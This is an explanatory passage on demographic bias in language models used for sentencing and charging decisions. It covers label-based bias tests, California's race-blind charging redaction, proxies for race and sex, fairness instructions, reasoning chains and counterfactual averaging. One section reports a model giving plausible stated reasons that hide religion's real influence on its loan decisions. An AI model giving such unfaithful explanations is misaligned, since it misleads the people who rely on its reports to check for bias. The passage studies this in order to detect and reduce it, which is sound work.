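A model that gives a lighter sentence after "Defendant is from an ethnic minority" might therefore give a heavier one to a defendant with a Uyghur name and no such label. JudiFair can't detect this, and the bias it measures with labels may even be the opposite of the bias in ordinary case files. A test could keep the facts the same and replace the ethnicity label with a name or home county typical of that group. It would also need rare Han names and remote Han counties for comparison, so that unfamiliarity alone couldn't explain the effect.

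### Which explanations predict a demographic gap

If models learn stereotypes from general text, or overcorrect for them after safety training, demographic attributes should affect their judgments more than other legally irrelevant facts do. Writers express stronger opinions about ethnic minorities than about procedural matters such as pretrial conferences, so safety data also focus on people. Because both explanations concern attitudes to groups, the difference should be largest for the attributes of defendants and victims.

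If a model's biases come from learning past judgments, the effects of demographic and non-demographic attributes should not differ in general. Attributes that accompany severe sentences in the records, such as court level and detention before trial, should have strong effects, while a judge's private life should have none. A model that tends to treat every stated fact as relevant would also respond similarly to both kinds of attribute, provided the statements were equally unusual. But JudiFair's more unusual statements are mostly about people, so this tendency alone could produce larger effects for demographic attributes.

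Most of the measured gap comes from labels about the judge, which suggests that its main cause is role-play or sensitivity to unusual statements rather than prejudice against defendants, even if overcorrection best explains the effect of ethnicity. To distinguish role-play from sensitivity to unusual statements, researchers could add odd facts about the judge that carry no stereotype, such as which floor the judge's office is on. If the floor changed sentences as much as the judge's religion did, the models would be reacting to the oddity of the statement, whereas if only religion mattered, they would be responding to the kind of person described.

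## What removing attributes or instructing the model changes

The judge's characteristics are the main source of the measured gap and the easiest to remove, because a court can leave them out of the prompt. Software can often delete a defendant's gender or sexual orientation too, unless the offence itself depends on it.

Non-demographic attributes are often harder to remove than demographic ones. Deleting the court's name wouldn't fully hide its level, because China has a separate prosecutors' office for each level of court and the case file also names that office. The dates of pre-trial detention are needed because Chinese courts deduct that time from the prison term, although a clerk could do the subtraction after the model proposes a sentence. The order of the evidence can't be removed, because evidence has to be presented in some order.

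### Redaction in race-blind charging

California already uses redaction on a large scale. Since January 2025, Section 741 of its Penal Code, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, has required prosecutors to decide from a redacted file whether to charge a suspect. They then read the full file and choose the specific charges. If they reverse their initial decision, they must record and explain the change. The same prosecutors carry out both reviews, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Race-Blind Charging Guidelines for Prosecutors* (2024), so they learn the suspect's race only after making the initial decision.

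Walia and colleagues built and validated bc2, free software that redacts police reports. Prosecutors used it to review at least 119,030 cases in 2025. The software first converts the report, including any scanned pages, to plain text. GPT-4.1 then finds the narrative part and, in a separate step, replaces names, places, physical descriptions and mentions of race with placeholders such as "[Victim 3]". Each person keeps the same placeholder throughout, so a reader can still follow who did what. The software rejects and repeats any redaction that changes too much of the remaining text.

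To find missed redactions, the researchers had a stronger model, GPT-5.5, check 1,067 reports, and corrected its judgements using a sample labelled by people. In 3.3% of reports, bc2 had left in at least one item that the law requires it to remove. The figure was 6.7% when they included locations, which the law doesn't cover. An early version had failed on 30% of reports, partly because it missed abbreviations such as "W/F" for a white woman. The researchers fixed these errors using the same reports on which they measured the improvement, so the final error rates may be slightly too low.

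Prosecutors' offices reported incomplete redaction in 0.7% of cases, or about 1.6% excluding Los Angeles, which referred more than half of the cases and gave no reasons for its failed reviews. Offices reported more than three times as often that the prosecutor already knew about the case or had seen identifying information. A language model avoids this problem if every query starts without a memory of earlier ones.

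Even a perfect redaction can leave clues about race. To measure them, Walia and colleagues had another model, Grok 4.3, rate how strongly each kind of clue in a report, such as clothing or neighbourhood, suggested that the arrested person was not White. A statistical model then predicted race from these ratings. The researchers repeated the prediction for each form of redaction, leaving out the ratings for the clues it would remove.

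The reported accuracy is an AUC. Given two reports from the same county, one about a White person and one about a non-White person, this is the probability that the model gives the non-White person the higher score. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Information available | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full report | 0.821 |
| After the redaction required by law | 0.702 |
| After bc2's wider redaction | 0.627 |
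| Only the alleged offence, county population and basic features of the text | 0.529 |

The last row is a realistic minimum because a prosecutor has to know the alleged offence and the county. Legally required redaction leaves the AUC 0.173 above that minimum, and bc2's wider redaction lowers the AUC by another 0.075. About a third of the signal in the full report remains after both.

The true remainder could be larger or smaller than calculated. The calculation assumes that the software misses nothing, which understates the remainder. But Grok seems to have rated the unredacted reports, so seeing a person's race may have influenced how it rated their clothing, which would overstate what a reader could infer from the redacted text.

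There is still little evidence that redaction changes charging decisions. In *Blind Justice*, Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021) found little sign of unequal treatment in one jurisdiction before they introduced redaction, and charging rates barely changed afterwards. Poggio (2025) reports in *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif* that Yolo County, which pioneered the system, also found no significant difference in charging by race. Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2024), in *Blind Justice*, registered a randomised trial to test whether redaction reduces bias or has side effects, such as changing charging rates for everybody. Walia and colleagues say the trial has ended but give no results.

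Redaction may reduce bias more in a language model that demonstrably reacts to a stated attribute than in prosecutors who showed little bias to begin with. But it doesn't guarantee an appropriate sentence. If gender is removed, a model may sentence every defendant as a man, since most defendants are men. Men and women would then be treated equally, but at whatever level the model sets for men.

### Proxies

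A **proxy** is a fact that reveals another fact. Suppose a Chinese court deletes a defendant's ethnicity, gender and savings, but the file still gives the name Aynur, an address in Kashgar and a court-appointed lawyer. The name suggests a Uyghur woman, the address makes this more likely, and the court-appointed lawyer suggests she couldn't afford to hire one. The court could replace the name with "Defendant 1", shorten the address to "a flat" and write "defence lawyer" without saying who chose the lawyer. Each replacement loses some detail, and the address might matter if the crime took place there.

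Ordinary words can reveal as much as names. In *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026) had language models guess people's sex from texts that other software had anonymised. On medical case descriptions, the models still reached an AUC of 0.89 (0.5 is chance), because words such as "he" and "wife" remained. Editing such words lowered the AUC to between 0.72 and 0.74.

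The researchers also replaced each of these words with its opposite, so that "he" became "she". In both the medical texts and a set of court judgments, the model then guessed the wrong sex for most people. A test that counted only correct guesses would therefore rate the swapped texts as very private. But when the researchers told the model about the swap, the average probability it gave to the correct sex in the medical texts rose from 0.25 to 0.77. A court that tests its redaction should check whether the remaining text predicts either the correct attribute or its opposite, because a sentencing model could respond to a reversed clue as easily as to a correct one.

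Some proxies are too subtle to catch with a list of forbidden words. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that gender remained easy to predict from German résumés written by language models, even after anonymisation and gender-neutral rewording. The words that helped predict it included "Sport" and the German for "results-oriented". Ethnicity was much harder to predict. These findings may not apply to court files, because police and court officials write differently from a model inventing a job applicant. They are still a reason to test whether a predictor can infer the removed attributes from redacted files, as well as searching for missed words.

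### Facts the law wants a court to consider

The main objection to redaction is that it can hide facts that should affect the sentence. A court that deletes every date of birth can't see that a defendant was 17 at the time of the crime. Deleting family details hides that a defendant is the only carer of a small child, which many courts may take into account.

A court can disclose a fact only when a legal rule calls for it. Instead of a birth date, the file could include "under 18 at the time of the crime" where that applies, and otherwise omit age. California does something similar with race. Its prosecutors may exclude hate crimes from blind review, because racial hostility can be part of what they have to prove. In other cases, a second review restores the removed information.

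Disclosing a defendant's circumstances to the model can reintroduce a proxy for a demographic attribute. For example, "only carer of a small child" suggests a woman, and a model might give a mother a larger reduction than a father. A court could limit this by asking for two drafts, one with the caring duties and one without. If the model proposes 20 months with them and 24 months without, the judge can see that they reduced the proposed sentence by four months, and can check whether the reduction stays the same when "mother" is changed to "father" in the file.

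This reply works only where people agree on which facts the law should consider. Brendon Woods, the chief public defender of Alameda County, told Poggio that blind charging won't undo the effect of heavier policing in Black and brown neighbourhoods. For that reason, some public defenders want prosecutors to treat race as a mitigating factor. Redaction can't settle that dispute, because redacting race already assumes that prosecutors should ignore it.

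### Telling the model to be fair

Instructing the model takes less work than redacting the file and leaves the file intact. Adding general legal principles to the prompt only partly closed the sexual-orientation gap in *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?*, and tests outside the law have had similarly mixed results. The best of four instructions in *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) reduced the largest gap between groups by 27% on average. In *RupeeBias* (2026), which tested financial guidance for Indian users, asking for a "fair and unbiased" answer reduced bias in many models but increased it in some, including GLM 5.1.

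Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, compared the effects of instructing a model and of withholding information from it. They gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions about loans, promotions and similar matters, stating the person's race and gender in some versions and omitting them in others. The table shows how far each model's answers moved from those it gave without this information. Shifts are measured in log-odds of "yes", so a shift of 3.85 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 98%.

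| Instruction | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The instructions partly reduced the differences between groups but moved the answers further from the blind answers. This can happen when an instruction changes the answers for every group, for example by making the model say "yes" more often. In sentencing, an instruction could similarly narrow the gap between men's and women's prison terms while adding six months to everyone's.

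Sending a redacted copy of the question to a fresh session of the same model and returning that answer to the first session removed the significant group biases. Both models mostly adopted the returned answer. The models were less reliable at doing the redaction themselves. Even when told to ignore race and gender, they consulted a fresh session in less than a third of cases, and most of Qwen's requests still contained gendered pronouns. A court would do better to have separate software redact every file.

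Developers can also train a model to ignore an attribute. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) rewards a model for giving equally good answers to matched prompts that differ in a demographic detail. This reduced the differences in answer quality, and the model still used the detail where it was relevant. A sentencing model would need to do the same, since a defendant's age should matter at 17 but not at 40. The method has to be tested on legal cases before anyone can rely on it there.

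### Reasoning and stated reasons

*Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (Pan, Daly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether asking a model to reason before it answers might help it disregard irrelevant facts. The study used real records from COMPAS, the American risk-assessment tool. Three models predicted whether each person would reoffend, once with the recorded race and once with it switched. Each model made both predictions with and without reasoning.

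Switching the race changed the prediction in 1.4% of the 11,430 usable pairs without reasoning and in 7.7% with reasoning. Reasoning removed 162 of the original disagreements and created 874 new ones.

These disagreements show inconsistency, but not necessarily bias. Across all nine combinations of model and task, which also covered income and credit, reasoning widened the average gap between groups in four, narrowed it in four and left it about the same in one. Any small change to the prompt may change the course of a long chain of reasoning, whether or not it concerns race.

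Another common technique is to sample many chains of reasoning and take a majority vote. This reduces randomness but can enlarge a bias. Suppose a model predicts reoffending in 60% of its chains when the defendant is Black and in 40% when an otherwise identical defendant is White. With one chain per case, the gap is 20 percentage points. With a majority vote over hundreds of chains, the model almost always predicts that the Black defendant will reoffend and almost never predicts it for the White defendant.

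Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, trained a small model to score each step in a chain of reasoning for fairness, then gave higher-scoring chains more weight in the final decision. On COMPAS data, this reduced the racial gap in false positives (people wrongly predicted to reoffend) by 25% to 75% without loss of accuracy. They trained the scoring model on labels from GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human reviewers on 75% of a sample, compared with 88% agreement among the reviewers.

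The method can only penalise a bias that appears in the written reasoning, and many biases don't appear there. Arcuschin and colleagues describe two loan applications that differ in one sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one for the stated reason that the applicant's debts were too high for their income, and approved the other for the stated reason that good credit outweighed the same debts. Neither explanation used religion as a reason. Among the pairs in which this sentence changed the decision, the model cited religion in only 12.4%.

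A judge would find either explanation sensible, since lenders do weigh debts against credit history. The same could happen in sentencing. A model might call a theft "planned" when the defendant is rich and "desperate" when the defendant is poor, and either word could fit the case file. An explanation that openly relies on gender is good evidence of bias, but the absence of any mention of gender is very weak evidence of fairness. The judge needs to see what the model would have proposed if the person's gender had been different.

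### Averaging over counterfactual versions

A court could go further and use those alternative proposals to set the sentence. For a case $x$ and an attribute with a set of values $V$, it would submit one version for each value and take the average:

$$\bar{y}(x)=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V} f(x,v)$$

Here $f(x,v)$ is the model's sentence when the file states value $v$. The defendant's real value has no effect on the result. For example, if a model gives a thief 34 months with no savings and 36 months with a million yuan, the court would use the average, 35 months, for both. This removes the two-month difference, but the poor thief serves a month longer.

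Averaging also works for some attributes that redaction can't remove. Software could submit the evidence in several orders, or replace a primary court with a higher one where both could lawfully hear the case. Six pieces of evidence can be ordered in 720 ways, so a court would have to choose some of the orders at random. It would also have to sample combinations of attributes, because JudiFair's 65 labels would produce about 37 billion billion combinations even if each label had only two values. A random sample of fifty would be practical, and the averaged result still wouldn't depend on the defendant's real attributes, provided the court chose the sample without looking at them.

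Every version of the file has to be internally consistent, or contradictions will affect the average. Averaging also does not remove any effect of mentioning an attribute at all. In Christian and Mazor's experiment, Qwen was more likely to say "yes" when the prompt stated race and gender than when it didn't, whichever groups it named. Redaction avoids this problem where it is possible.

Neither method helps with an attribute that nobody has listed. If the same model also adds three months when the defendant's written statement is informal, and the court averages only over wealth, the extra three months remain.

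| Defendant's statement | No savings | A million yuan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 34 months | 36 months | 35 months |
| Informal | 37 months | 39 months | 38 months |

The effect of wealth disappears, but the three months remain because the informal statement is in both versions. If poor defendants more often write informally, they will still get longer sentences on average.

Arcuschin and colleagues found that writing formality, English proficiency and fluency in Spanish affected decisions, which earlier manual analyses had not covered. Their software gives a language model about 30 files and has it list features that might influence a decision. It then adds or removes each feature in hundreds or thousands of other files and tests whether the decisions change. A court could run such a search on its own cases and average the decisions across versions of each case with and without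 the features it found, but any influential feature that the model failed to list would remain in every version.
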